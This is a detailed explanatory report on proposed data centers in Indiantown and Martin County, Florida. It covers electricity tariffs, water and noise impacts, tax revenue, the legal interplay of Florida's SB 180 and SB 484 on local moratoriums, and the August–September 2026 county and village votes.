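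Reichert raised a different objection, telling Inside Climate News that FPL was offering "a sweetheart deal" to data centers near its existing lines. The published prices are not enough to show whether she is right. Customers in the three zones pay $26.28 per kilowatt each month for demand and generation together. Elsewhere the demand charge is $4.08, and the generation charge is still to be calculated. The zones are cheaper only if the generation charge elsewhere is above $22.20 per kilowatt, nearly twice the generation charge at Tesoro.

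The Florida Office of Public Counsel, which represents utility customers, appealed the commission's rate order to the Florida Supreme Court on February 17, 2026. Consumer groups have described the $7 billion settlement as the largest in US history. The settlement could raise household bills whether or not anyone builds a data center in Martin County, so a higher bill in 2026 is not evidence that data centers caused the increase.

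### How 100 megawatts compares with the county's homes

A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts, Martin County's threshold for tax negotiations, would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. That is as much electricity as about 66,000 average Florida households use, at roughly 1,100 kilowatt-hours a month, or 13.2 megawatt-hours a year, each. The county's 166,281 residents make up about 72,000 households if 2.3 people live in each, so the data center would use about nine-tenths as much electricity as all of the county's households combined.

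The figure would fall to about 56,000 homes for a data center that only just met the tariff's 85 percent load factor. It measures only energy use. FPL runs one grid across much of Florida, so a new data center would not take power from particular houses in Stuart or Indiantown.

A hyperscale campus could draw much more than 100 megawatts. Coverage of the first Silver Fox plan gave its floor area but not its power demand, so the nearest comparison is Project Tango. The Western Palm Beach Community Alliance (2026), a residents' group, wrote in a letter opposing Tango that Florida's biggest existing data center needs 35 megawatts and that Tango would need more than 17 times as much. That is about 600 megawatts in a little over 1 million square feet. At the same density, the 2-million-square-foot Silver Fox campus would have drawn around 1,000 megawatts, a third of all the power available in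 the three special zones. This is only a guess, because the campus included an AI laboratory and the density of computers varies widely. But it suggests that Inside Climate News' comparison of a hyperscale data center to 500,000 homes, or about 750 megawatts, is not absurd for a project of that size.

### Noise, generators and land

Florida has no noise measurements from a hyperscale data center yet, because no data center in the state is close to that size. The Alliance argues, based on facilities elsewhere, that both high- and low-frequency sound harms nearby residents. It is not aware of any such harm from Florida's existing, smaller data centers.

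Fan noise is partly predictable. Four hundred identical fans, roughly the number planned in Vineland, are about 26 decibels louder than one fan at the same distance. A rise of 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud to most people. Over open ground, the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the fans' location on the property matters a great deal. A village could require a noise study based on the actual equipment and set a limit at the property line, including at night, when the surroundings are quiet.

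Backup generators add occasional noise and pollution. They usually burn diesel, and a 100-megawatt data center would need more than 30 of them at 3 megawatts each, a common size. The Alliance names nitrogen oxides and fine particles as the main pollutants. The amounts depend on how long the engines run. They usually run only for short tests, but in Martin County they would run longer during long outages after hurricanes. On-site power plants, by contrast, may run continuously. The Vineland developer has proposed one, and residents there have raised concerns about air quality.

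Buildings would occupy a fairly small part of the land. Two million square feet of floor space on one story would cover 46 acres, and the Silver Fox property has 606. Roads, substations and lakes take up much of the rest of a campus. Because of the property's wetlands and wildlife, deciding where to build is harder than finding enough room. WPTV reported that water district officials had seen signs of gopher tortoises, which Florida lists as threatened. More than three-quarters of the unprotected land in the Florida Wildlife Corridor, a network of habitat that lets animals move across the state, is agricultural. Paul Owens, who leads the conservation group 1000 Friends of Florida, worries that large projects could cut that land into disconnected pieces.

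### Taxes, jobs and the village's finances

For a place with so few taxpayers, the case for a data center is strong. It can put a very expensive building on land that yields little tax, and it brings hardly any new residents who need schools, parks or police. With a true closed-loop cooling system, it would use far less of the village's water than the thousands of new residents the water district already expects. The state's electricity rules put most of the cost of new power plants on the operator. FPL's lines already cross the area, so building there could avoid some of the new transmission that another site would need.

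Jenn Pellegrino, president of the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America Action, made the same case against a moratorium in Citrus County. She said a pause would turn away billions of dollars in investment, hundreds of well-paid jobs and tax revenue that could relieve working families. As an example, she said she expects a data center in Fort Meade to generate "hundreds of millions in city revenue" (Costeines, 2026, *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*). This advocate's estimate is for a campus twice the size of the first Silver Fox plan, and she did not say how many years the revenue would take to collect.

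A large data center could add substantially to Indiantown's property tax revenue. Florida local governments set property tax in mills, and one mill is $1 for every $1,000 of taxable value. Each mill on a data center with a taxable value of $1 billion would bring the village $1 million a year, or about $150 per resident. By comparison, the village planned to put $280,000 of local money into its $33.4 million water plant and get the rest from the state. It expected to cover the plant's operating costs from its own budget. FPL is already the village's largest taxpayer, so a data center with a different owner would make the village less dependent on one company.

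The costs could also be large. The new water plant costs $16.7 million for each million gallons of daily capacity. If a 100-megawatt data center used evaporative cooling and took its water from the village, its share of that capacity would cost nearly $16 million. A one-mill tax on the same $1 billion value would take about 16 years to raise that much. In April, Karen Onsager proposed a large deposit toward the water plant to collect that kind of cost from the developer at the start. If the data center used closed-loop cooling instead, its share would cost far less, and the village would keep nearly all the revenue.

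Tax revenue can also be lower than a project's announced value suggests. Much of that value is in computers, which lose most of their worth within a few years, so the taxable value falls unless the operator keeps buying new ones. Governments sometimes grant tax breaks as well. In Vineland, the developer promised to become one of the city's largest taxpayers, and the city approved a tax exemption for it, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. Martin County's toolkit allows a similar concession but does not commit the village to one. Anyone estimating the benefit to Indiantown would need the project's taxable value for each year, after any tax break.

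Silver Fox's estimate of 300 permanent workers is similar to the more than 200 promised for the 300-megawatt project in Vineland, but it is very few for 2 million square feet of building. In Delaware, where a developer promised thousands of jobs from a 1.2-gigawatt data center, a resident objected that the jobs were "not commensurate" with its size, according to WHYY's *New Castle County residents fight back against proposed data center*. Totals in the thousands generally include construction workers, who leave when the building is finished.

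For Indiantown, though, 300 jobs would be one for every 22 residents, in a village where much of the work is seasonal farm labor. It is unclear how many would go to residents, since technicians and electricians can commute from Stuart or Port St. Lucie, and neither the zoning of the Silver Fox property nor FPL's tariff requires local hiring. The village would need an agreement with the developer to secure a training program or a hiring commitment, and it has the most bargaining power before it approves a site plan.

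## What Florida law lets local governments pause

Florida's counties and municipalities can regulate land use only as far as state law allows, and two recent laws affect data center moratoriums. SB 180, passed in 2025, bars nearly all of them from adopting stricter land use rules until October 1, 2027. SB 484, passed in 2026, preserves their planning authority over data centers and other very large users of electricity.

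### What SB 180 forbids

SB 180 began as a hurricane recovery bill. Its sponsor, Senator Nick DiCeglie of St. Petersburg, wanted to keep local governments from delaying reconstruction with building moratoriums. The enacted law, *Ch. 2025-190*, Laws of Florida (2025), restricts much more than those moratoriums.

Section 28 applies to every county in the federal disaster declarations for Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, which struck Florida in 2024, and to every municipality in those counties. Martin County is in the Milton declaration, so the section applies to Indiantown too. Arza, Gassant and colleagues (2026), in *Florida 2026 Legislative Session*, a law firm's summary for developers, put the coverage at "virtually every county in Florida." These governments may not propose or adopt:

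- a moratorium on building or rebuilding "any property damaged by such hurricanes"
- a "more restrictive or burdensome" amendment to the comprehensive plan or land development regulations
- a more restrictive or burdensome procedure for reviewing or approving a site plan or permit

The ban lasts until October 1, 2027, and reaches back to August 1, 2024. A measure that violates it is void from the start.

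The moratorium clause in section 28 of SB 180 covers only storm-damaged property, although people often describe the law as a ban on moratoriums. The clause doesn't apply to vacant industrial land that the hurricanes left unharmed. The greater obstacle for Martin County and Indiantown is the clause on stricter regulations, which isn't limited to damaged property. State law defines a land development regulation as an ordinance for "the regulation of any aspect of development," according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). An ordinance that halts one kind of building seems to fit that definition, and Indiantown's attorney classified a moratorium as a land development regulation.

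Local governments can reasonably reply that if the clause on stricter regulations already banned every moratorium, the legislature had no need for a separate clause about storm-damaged property. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. Section 18 of the same law, which covers future hurricanes, bars a moratorium on "any property," so the drafters knew how to write a broader ban. But legislatures often write overlapping prohibitions to be safe, and an ordinance can be both a moratorium and a land development regulation.

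On August 7, 2026, a circuit judge read the clause on stricter regulations broadly enough to cover fee increases. Palm Coast, in Flagler County, had raised the fees that builders pay toward fire protection, parks and transportation by a combined $5,881 for a single-family home. Judge Sandra Upchurch found that the higher fees were a land development regulation and more burdensome than before, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026). If a fee increase falls under the clause, a one-year halt very likely does too. However, a trial judge's decision does not bind other Florida courts. The City of Palm Coast (2026) disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal.

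Section 18 has no end date, and it applies for one year after a hurricane makes landfall. It covers any county that is in a federal disaster declaration and at least partly within 100 miles of the storm's track, along with that county's municipalities. The Florida peninsula is less than 200 miles wide, so one storm could bring counties on both coasts under the section. If Martin County came under it, the county could no longer argue that its land was undamaged.

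A moratorium normally gives staff time to write permanent rules, but section 28 of SB 180 bars a county from proposing stricter ones before October 1, 2027. Martin County's one-year moratorium ends about four weeks after that date. The county took nine weeks to adopt the moratorium, so it would have trouble finishing permanent rules before the moratorium ends, unless SB 484 allows it to start sooner.

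A landowner can agree to tighter rules in the meantime. Section 28 lets a local government enforce a zoning change, site plan or permit that a private owner applied for on their own property. SB 180 probably would not have blocked the data center ban that Daisy Sullivan wanted in the Tesoro Groves agreement if FPL had accepted it as part of its own application. The exemption would also cover limits on water use or noise that a developer accepted in its site plan.

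### Who can sue

The Florida Department of Commerce reviews changes to comprehensive plans and has rejected some under SB 180. But local governments do not ordinarily need the department's approval for a zoning ordinance, so someone usually has to sue to stop a moratorium.

Section 28 allows any resident of the county or municipality, or "the owner of a business in" it, to sue. Silver Fox 606 owns land in Indiantown, but a court might not regard a company holding vacant land as a business there. Even then, any resident who supported the project could sue instead.

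The plaintiff can ask a court to declare the measure void and bar the government from enforcing it. Once the complaint shows a violation, the plaintiff is entitled to a preliminary injunction, which suspends the measure while the case continues. In other cases, plaintiffs usually have to show more, including harm that money could not repair. A court could therefore suspend a pause within weeks of a lawsuit.

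A successful plaintiff also recovers attorney fees and costs. Section 28 does not expressly give developers compensation for the delay, although its fee clause mentions damages. The fees alone could be a serious expense for Indiantown, which planned to put only $280,000 of local money into its new water plant.

A local government can avoid a fee award by withdrawing or repealing the challenged measure in time. After written notice of a violation, it has 14 days to withdraw a proposed measure. If it has already adopted the measure, it has 14 days to announce a repeal and 14 more to complete it. A council could therefore adopt a pause, wait for written notice and repeal the pause without owing the other side's fees. The schedule would be tight, since repealing an ordinance takes another ordinance, and Indiantown scheduled the two readings of its moratorium 14 days apart.

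That protection also depends on the opponent sending a notice. Section 28 does not require notice before a lawsuit, so a developer could go directly to court. Section 18 requires notice but allows "any person" to sue, including someone with no home or business in the area.

### The lawsuits against SB 180

Twenty-five cities and counties sued to overturn the law in the fall of 2025. Their complaint, Weiss Serota Helfman Cole & Bierman's *SB 180 Complaint For Declaratory Relief* (2025), argued that the law violates the state constitution by covering more than one subject. It also argued that the law imposes costs on local governments without state money and intrudes on home rule, their constitutional power to run their own affairs. WFSU (2025) reported that the conservation group 1000 Friends of Florida and an Orange County resident filed a similar suit a week later.

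The local governments gave examples of what the law had stopped. In July 2025 the Department of Commerce declared an amendment to Orange County's comprehensive plan void. According to The Invading Sea (2025), the suit alleged that the department never identified what the amendment was more restrictive than. The town of Windermere postponed an ordinance to protect trees. Ocoee, a city in Orange County, challenged the rejection of its own plan before an administrative judge and lost. Saunders reported that the judge wrote that the department had reviewed the plan and, "rightly or wrongly," found it void. That wording suggests he did not decide whether the department had applied SB 180 correctly.

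Critics also object that a hurricane law now keeps local governments from tightening their rules after a flood. Becky Troutman, a commissioner in inland Polk County, recalled that water took three weeks to recede from some neighborhoods after Hurricane Milton (Reed, 2026, *How Florida Ties Localities' Hands*). Stricter drainage standards for new subdivisions would count as "more restrictive or burdensome," just as a data center pause would.

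The courts have so far left SB 180 in force. In December 2025, a Leon County judge refused to block the law during the litigation, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025). Judge Angela Dempsey later dismissed most of the local governments' claims. Arza and colleagues dated that ruling to February 2026, but Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, described a written order of March 31. Dempsey may have ruled in February and issued the written order in March.

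The claim about unfunded costs survived, according to both accounts, and was still pending in late July. Hoodline also reported that Dempsey let the Orange County resident, Rachel Hildebrand, continue with claims that the law is arbitrary and unconstitutionally vague. Hildebrand lives across the street from land that its owner could redevelop more intensively under SB 180.

The vagueness claim is somewhat persuasive for a long comprehensive plan, which may tighten some rules and loosen others. It would help less in defending a moratorium, because a complete halt to a use that the zoning code permits is more restrictive than the code, even if "more restrictive" is unclear in closer cases. A ruling that struck down the whole section would help Martin County, but the county cannot count on getting one before its pause expires.

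### The failed attempt to narrow it

DiCeglie came to agree with some of the critics, telling the Senate in February 2026 that his law, as implemented, "cast too wide a net," FlaglerLive reported. His new bill, SB 840, passed the Senate 38-0. Under it, the law would have applied within 50 miles of a hurricane's track instead of 100, and local governments could have imposed moratoriums to protect drinking water, sewers and stormwater systems.

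According to the Florida Senate's analysis, the bill would have ended the restrictions tied to the 2024 hurricanes on June 30, 2026, eight weeks before Martin County's commissioners asked for a moratorium. Even if another hurricane had brought new restrictions, Indiantown could have based a pause on the poor condition of its water system.

The House never voted on SB 840, which died in a House subcommittee on March 13, according to FastDemocracy's *Land Use Regulations for Local Governments Affected by Natural Disasters* (2026). A House companion, which would also have set rules for pending applications, died in the same subcommittee that day, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1465* (2026). SB 218, another Senate bill on the same subject, reached the House on March 5 but never reached a committee there and also died on March 13, according to BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 218* (2026).

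The legislature can take up the subject again when its next session opens on March 2, 2027. The Florida League of Cities' *2026 Legislative Final Report* (2026) predicts that many of the issues that failed in 2026 will return. Most new Florida laws take effect in July, and an amendment that took effect in July 2027 would give Martin County about three extra months to write permanent rules.

### What SB 484 requires of large data centers

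SB 484 passed the Senate 31-6 and the House 92-16, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*. As enacted, *CS for CS for SB 484* (Florida Senate, 2026) applies to a data center or other customer that expects a monthly peak of at least 50 megawatts at one location, measured as the highest average demand over any 15 minutes. Companies that share a site under a colocation agreement count as one customer, and a customer cannot split its load among several connections to stay under the threshold.

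The law provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" over comprehensive planning and land development regulation "granted by law" with respect to these customers. It also prevents a developer from treating a data center as an electric substation, which closes a possible loophole because a separate Florida statute limits how far local governments can restrict substations.

Electric utilities must charge each large customer its full cost of service, including new power plants and transmission, and protect other customers if that customer fails to pay. They had until October 1, 2026, to file rates that comply. FPL's tariff already included most of the tools the law allows for this, such as minimum bills, financial guarantees and exit fees. Utilities may not knowingly serve a large customer that is based in a "foreign country of concern" or that such a country's government owns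 or controls. They must also retain the right to cut a data center's power in an emergency to keep the grid stable.

To get its own permit to withdraw water, a large data center must show that the use is reasonable, consistent with the public interest and harmless to existing legal users. The water management district must hold a hearing first. It must refuse the permit if the withdrawal would harm local water resources or if local zoning prohibits the use. The district must also require reclaimed water where a suitable supply reaches the property line and using it is practical. An applicant asking for at least 100,000 gallons a day must list its water sources, uses and losses and submit a conservation plan.

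These water rules might not cover a data center in Indiantown. They apply to a data center that seeks its own water allocation, but a customer of the village utility would ordinarily draw on the village's permit. The village would then have to set the limits itself, in a site plan or service agreement.

SB 484 modestly limits secrecy. A company considering a move or expansion in Florida can ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months, but data centers can no longer get the 12-month extension available to other businesses. An earlier version would have banned agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements, according to LobbyTools' *SB 484 Data Centers* (2026). The enacted text has no such ban, so a project like Silver Fox could still go forward for months without the public knowing who would run it.

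Most of SB 484 took effect on July 1, 2026, but the planning section took effect when the bill became law, on May 8 according to LegiScan's *Data Centers* (2026). Residents had petitioned to delay the Tesoro Groves vote until July, but holding it on April 30 probably did not exempt future projects from the new law. FPL had not applied to build a data center, and the new water rules would apply to a permit application regardless of when the village rezoned the land.

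The law also requires an independent study of how large data centers affect taxes, water, land, energy and public health. The study is due by July 1, 2027, so Martin County should have the findings almost four months before its moratorium ends.

### Whether SB 484 allows a pause

Supporters of a pause argue that SB 484 is the later and more specific law, which courts generally prefer when two statutes conflict. The legislature also wrote that it intends the issues data centers raise to "be addressed through local comprehensive planning and land development regulations." If nearly every county must wait until October 2027 to adopt a stricter regulation, local governments could do little to carry out that intention for almost 17 months after the planning section took effect.

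Opponents reply that SB 484, which mentions neither SB 180 nor moratoriums, did not repeal the ban. To "maintain" an authority means to keep an existing one, and the authority "granted by law" in May 2026 was already subject to SB 180. Courts are also reluctant to find that one statute implicitly repealed another, and they first try to give effect to both.

The wording of SB 484 favors the opponents. The legislature knew how to override another statute, since the water section requires a hearing "notwithstanding" an existing provision on permits, but it put no such phrase in the planning section. Even if SB 180 remains fully in force, the planning section still has a purpose, because it prevents a developer from arguing that the new state rules on electricity and water have replaced local zoning. Local governments can also still enforce their existing rules and decide whether to grant an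 owner's rezoning request.

SB 484 concerns a particular kind of customer, and SB 180 concerns particular counties during a limited period. Because both laws are specific, a court could reasonably treat either one as the exception to the other.

Opponents can also point out that the legislature that passed SB 484 did not pass SB 840, which would have loosened SB 180. This argument is weaker because the Senate approved SB 840 unanimously and the House never voted on it, so the bill's failure is poor evidence of what the members who voted for SB 484 intended.

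The best case for a moratorium may therefore rest on SB 180's own clause about storm-damaged property. This puts a local government's lawyers in an awkward position, because they would want to call the moratorium a land development regulation to use the authority SB 484 preserves, but call it something else to avoid SB 180's clause on stricter regulations. They can make both arguments in the alternative, but a judge would notice the tension.

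Even if supporters are right about SB 484, it protects only pauses on data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Palm Beach County uses the same threshold, but the law would not protect pauses on smaller projects in counties with a lower threshold, such as Pasco, or none, such as Clay. The safest ordinance would use the state's definition.

A local government could also ask the Florida attorney general for an advisory opinion before it acts. The opinion would not bind a court, but it would give council members some support for their decision and might discourage the losing side from suing.

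### What protects an application already filed

A valid pause may not apply to a project if the developer filed first, as one did for a site on Kanner Highway before Martin County voted. Several overlapping rules determine whether the old zoning still applies to such a project.

A Florida local government can often apply a zoning rule it adopts after an applicant files, if the change was already pending at the time of filing. To decide whether a change was pending, a state appeals court in *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980) looked for active, documented work on it by the officials responsible. A resident's complaint or a council member's passing remark would not meet that standard.

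This principle is the basis for zoning in progress, the hold on new applications while staff write new rules. SB 180 makes such a hold riskier than usual, because the hold could count as a more burdensome procedure for reviewing permits. A hold also depends on the ordinance behind it, so if SB 180 forbids the county to adopt the moratorium, the county has no valid pending change to enforce.

Approval gives a landowner stronger protection than an application does. A development order, the official decision on a development permit, vests certain rights in the land, according to the Florida Senate's analysis. Later rules cannot take away vested rights. Under state law, a rezoning is a development permit, so FPL could argue that the April vote secured the uses listed in the Tesoro Groves agreement, including data processing centers. The argument would be stronger once FPL had an approved site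 plan and had started building.

A developer without a vested right may claim equitable estoppel, which prevents a government from changing its position unfairly. The Florida Supreme Court applied it in *Hollywood Beach Hotel Co. v. City of Hollywood* (1976). The owner must have relied in good faith on something the government did or failed to do, and then spent so much or changed position so far that destroying the right would be unjust. Silver Fox 606 paid $17.5 million for its land before the village had approved anything, and buying land in the expectation that its zoning will stay the same is usually not enough.

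State law also generally gives a local government 120 days to decide on a complete application, or 180 days if the decision requires a public hearing. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 1080* (2025) proposed fee refunds for applicants when a county misses its deadlines, and the governor approved the final bill on June 24, 2025, according to LegiPlex (2025). A refund does not give the applicant permission to build, and it would be trivial compared with the cost of a large data center. The deadlines still make it harder for a county to leave a complete application undecided for a year. An ordinance that stops staff from accepting new applications avoids much of this constraint, because the review period never starts.

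Owners can also seek compensation under the Bert Harris Act, a 1995 Florida law on private property rights, when a government action places an "inordinate burden" on an existing use of land or on a vested right to a specific use. An "existing use" can include a foreseeable future use that suits the property, is compatible with neighboring land and is not speculative. The owner of an industrial site where the code already allows data centers could try to argue that a data center meets this definition.

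The act generally excludes temporary effects, but it may cover a restriction on development that lasts more than a year. This probably helps explain why so many Florida moratoriums last exactly 12 months. Leon County's 18-month pause carries more risk of a claim, and so would an extension in Martin County. An owner would still have to prove a loss of market value, which is difficult while the restriction has a known end date and the land keeps its industrial zoning.

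### What other counties have done

Martin County acted fairly late compared with other Florida counties. Clay, Hernando and Lake counties all advanced 12-month moratoriums on a single day in June 2026 (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day*, 2026). "Ban" in the headline was an exaggeration, since the measures were temporary. Pasco County enacted a one-year pause on July 14 to study how data centers affect neighborhoods and utilities (Arradondo, *Florida data center freeze*, 2026).

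The Palm Beach County staff report and news coverage identify at least 15 Florida counties, including Martin, that had adopted or advanced a pause by the end of October. Some people have claimed that 38 of the state's 67 counties had adopted or were considering one. That number is plausible, but it depends on whether "considering" includes early steps, such as a commissioner's request for a presentation, or only later ones, such as an ordinance awaiting its final vote.

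Palm Beach County began with zoning in progress and then adopted a moratorium. Acting in that order gives a county its best chance of stopping applications that arrive while it drafts the ordinance. It does less to stop a project already in the approval process, which is why Project Tango has been so contentious. Opponents estimate that the project's demand would be about 12 times the county's threshold, so its size would not exempt it. To avoid the moratorium, the developer has to rely on when it applied and on any approvals the property already had.

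DeSoto County avoided that dispute by exempting a project that was already pending. With an exemption, the pause doesn't apply to the company with the strongest reason to sue, and a claim of unfair reliance becomes much harder to bring. But the pause also doesn't stop the data center closest to construction, which could defeat the purpose for residents who want a moratorium because of that particular proposal.

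Citrus County's moratorium has no power threshold, so developers cannot avoid it by designing a project to fall just below a limit. But it also halts small data centers that would use little water or power. Anyone defending the moratorium under SB 484 would have to explain why a law about 50-megawatt customers justifies pausing much smaller data centers.

Escambia County chose a general ordinance instead of a moratorium. Permanent standards do not expire after a year, and developers know what they have to satisfy. But SB 180 still applies, because it restricts stricter regulations as well as moratoriums. Permanent rules may be more open to legal challenge, because a county could not defend them by pointing to the narrow clause on storm-damaged property. They would be safer where the old code did not allow data centers at all, since a rule that allows them under conditions is less restrictive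 than the one it replaced.

No lawsuit against a Florida data center pause had attracted wide attention by early December 2026, although a developer could file one in a county courthouse without attracting much notice. The lack of a prominent case does not show that the pauses are lawful. Few developers are ready to build, and one that will later need a council's approval may prefer to wait a year instead of suing the people who will vote on its site plan. If nobody sues, a pause can last its full term even if SB 180 made it void from the start.

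## The August votes and the special meeting of September 1, 2026

### The village election

On August 18, Indiantown's voters replaced three of the five village council members, according to WQCS's *Martin County primary results* (2026).

| Seat | Winner | Incumbent | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Christa Miley, 39.4% | Carmine Dipaolo, 32.1% | Octavius Thompson, 8.5% |
| 4 | Anthony Dowling, 51.6% | Angelina Perez, 32.1% | Ana Farias, 16.3% |
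| 5 | Janet Hernandez, 63.7% | Karen Onsager, 36.3% | none |

The shares for Seat 3 add up to only 80 percent. Thompson probably received 28.5 percent, which would bring the total to 100 and still leave Miley the winner.

Dowling and Hernandez had both served on the village's first council in 2018. Dowling, an Army veteran, had also helped incorporate the village. Miley, a correctional officer, had sat on the planning and zoning board, where she voted against the Tesoro Groves agreement in April.

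Voters in Indiantown, a village of 6,700, are not polled, so it is hard to establish how much data centers affected the election. Dowling, whose priorities included opposing them, won a majority against two opponents. The incumbents ran less than four months after the council unanimously approved the Tesoro Groves agreement over the objections of a packed chamber.

But neither Miley nor Hernandez listed data centers as a priority. Both listed "smart growth" and infrastructure, while Miley added public safety and Hernandez added government transparency. The results also do not match the incumbents' positions. In July, Onsager had proposed a 90-day pause on data center applications, and Dipaolo, then the mayor, had argued against it. If voters had cared only about a pause, Onsager should have done much better than Dipaolo, but her share of the vote was only four points higher. She also had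 only one opponent, because a third candidate had withdrawn, according to the Village of Indiantown's *2026 Candidate Information*.

About two-thirds of voters rejected each incumbent, which suggests they were judging the council as a group. Kimberly Jackson Brown, a resident, later said that the old council "had lost the trust of the people," as reported in WPTV's *Indiantown's new interim village manager vows transparency after surprise appointment* (2026). Data centers were probably a large part of the reason, since so many residents felt that officials had withheld information about the proposals, but the election was not a referendum on a moratorium.

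### The county orders a proposal

Martin County's commissioners met a week later, on August 25. Their agenda included no vote on data centers, according to WJNO's *Martin Is Latest Florida County To Consider Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026), but residents came to ask for one.

One resident told the commissioners that the technology itself was less of a concern than everything that comes with a hyperscale data center, including substations, generators and new roads, in places "never designed for this scale of use." Another speaker said that people should learn what a project would do to them before it was built. Ann Vandersteel raised the issues of property values and who would pay, and urged the commissioners to act before any project moved forward, according to WPTV's *Martin County commissioners move toward pause on data center development*.

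James Fishback, a former Republican candidate for governor, asked why the county would want a data center and warned that one would raise electric bills. But WJNO pointed out that a new state law bars utilities from passing the cost of serving data centers on to other customers.

Commissioner Edward Ciampi then moved to have staff bring back a proposal for a one-year moratorium. He said that 38 Florida counties had adopted a pause or were considering one. He also said that the commissioners were not experts and wanted to hear from people who were, but he wanted to stop development while they did so, "before this thing gets sideways," WQCS reported.

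Stacey Hetherington, who had not run for reelection, was concerned about the county's legal position and asked for a presentation before any motion that committed the county to a moratorium. This would have let the commissioners find out whether they could defend a moratorium before they started work on one, but developers could have kept applying in the meantime.

The county attorney, Elysse Elder, called the law a "gray area." She said that SB 180 restricts counties, but that the later SB 484 calls for local planning and land development regulations to address data centers. She thought that SB 484, read together with SB 180, would "kind of provide an avenue" for a moratorium. She also said that SB 484 encourages local governments to enact data center ordinances, a somewhat generous reading, since the law only preserves the authority they already had. Elder's advice gave the commissioners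 enough support to begin, but she did not promise that a moratorium would survive a lawsuit.

The motion passed 4-1, with Hetherington opposed. It directed staff to prepare a proposal but did not pause applications, so developers could still apply. WPTV reported that the commissioners would discuss a moratorium at their next meeting, while WJNO reported that they had set no date.

Commissioner Eileen Vargas said that the year was "not hard and fast" and that the county might need longer, because the subject was still changing. An extension would improve landowners' chances of winning compensation under the Bert Harris Act.

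### Indiantown calls a special meeting

The new village council took up the subject within days. One resident told the council that two data center proposals had advanced in the village's review process on August 24 alone. "Things are moving through your portal so fast," the resident said. WQCS did not identify the two proposals.

Hernandez asked for a workshop on large developments, a look at a moratorium, and a zoning-in-progress measure for hyperscale data centers. She said she did not intend to create "unnecessary burdensome regulations" and only wanted time to review the village's water and utility capacity. She may have chosen those words to avoid conflict with SB 180, as Onsager had in July.

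The village attorney, Wade Vose, still thought SB 180 ruled out a moratorium, but this time he put his concerns aside and listed the steps for adopting one. He offered to work as quickly as possible and have something for the members to review by their next meeting.

Hernandez had called her proposal both an ordinance and a resolution. Florida municipalities generally use resolutions for administrative or temporary matters. A resolution needs only one vote, so the council could pass one in a single evening, but it could not amend the zoning code with one.

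Bob Raynes, an attorney for Silver Fox 606, objected before the village had drafted anything. He said his client had property rights, as well as expectations dating from when it acquired the property. He also argued that SB 180 prohibited both a moratorium and zoning in progress. The SB 180 argument was stronger than the one about expectations, and the village could not easily dismiss it because its own attorney broadly agreed with him.

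The council voted unanimously to hold a special meeting on September 1 to discuss a pause and decide whether to give staff formal direction. All five members could support the meeting regardless of their views on data centers because the vote did not commit them to a pause.

### Talks or a lawsuit

On September 1 the council considered what WPTV described as a resolution to pause data center applications. One speaker called it a "one year pause." As a resolution, it could probably have done no more than direct staff to draft a moratorium ordinance and hold new applications in the meantime. The village would still have had to complete the steps Vose had listed.

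A second attorney for Silver Fox, Ethan Loeb, offered the council what he called two pathways. In the first, the council would not vote that night, Silver Fox would hold an open house, and its "end user," the company that would operate the data center, would come to Indiantown and answer questions. In the second, he said, "there is going to be a lawsuit that is filed."

The mention of an end user was significant because residents had been trying since February to find out who would run the computers. If Loeb was right, a company was interested enough to send someone to the village, although he did not name it in the remarks WQCS reported.

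The offer was also rather one-sided. Loeb called it a "cool down period," but in those remarks he asked the council to wait without saying that Silver Fox would delay a new application. The company submitted its "waterless" design that same month.

The threat of a lawsuit was credible. SB 180 covers proposed rules as well as adopted ones, so Silver Fox might have been able to sue before an ordinance was adopted.

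### What residents told the council

Public comment lasted for hours. Carroll McAlister, a lifelong Indiantown resident, said the village was losing its rural way of life and that she did not want it to become "an industrial corridor." Another resident objected to taking farmland for data centers. A third asked the council to slow down and study risks it might be unable to reverse.

Jean Wright said the village had told residents to ignore what they saw on social media and then communicated very little over the following months. She saw the threat of a lawsuit as another reason for studies and public involvement before the village made any decisions.

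Eric Miller wanted a pause to last until the village's infrastructure could handle "12 million more square feet of roof." He did not explain the figure in the remarks WPTV quoted. It is three times the combined total of the first Silver Fox plan and the reported building limit at Tesoro Groves, so he must have been counting other projects or using a much larger estimate for those two. His point about infrastructure doesn't depend on the figure, because the village's water plant could not have supported even one large data center with evaporative cooling.

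Other residents opposed the pause. One said data centers could be "a game changer for the village" if it zoned them properly. Another asked the council to reject the pause and use the time to learn, arguing that "keeping the door open does not approve data centers."

That argument is hard to reconcile with Loeb's claim that data centers were already a permitted use on Silver Fox's land. If he was right, the council would have had little basis for later rejecting a data center there because it disliked what it had learned, so leaving the option open would have come close to approving the project.

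Rory Greenberg, the landowner who promised to clean up his contaminated property, also made a case based on revenue. He said that anyone who had sat through a village budget hearing understood "the bottom-line reality" of its finances. He added that closed-loop cooling could make a data center a good neighbor. WQCS reported no dollar figures from him, so the council could not have weighed the revenue against the cost of serving the project.

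### Fishback's legal claim

Fishback had followed the issue from the county commission to the village council. He told its members that SB 180 "was the law" but that "SB 464," which Governor Ron DeSantis had signed, directly overrode parts of it and gave the council the power to act.

He almost certainly meant SB 484. He had spoken a week earlier at the county meeting where Elder described that law, and his account of SB 464 is a stronger version of hers. Charlotte County (2026), on Florida's southwest coast, had likewise told residents in June that a new state law gave local governments authority to regulate data centers.

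Even with the number corrected, he overstated the law. SB 484 could override SB 180 only by implication, not "directly," and the village needed advice on whether it did.

### The 4-1 vote

The council voted 4-1 not to go ahead with the pause that night. A majority agreed to wait until an interim village attorney could give them a legal opinion. WPTV reported that the members were worried about the wording of the resolution and wanted language that would withstand a lawsuit. The station described the vote as "against pausing data center applications," which is accurate about the immediate effect but could suggest that the members had rejected the idea.

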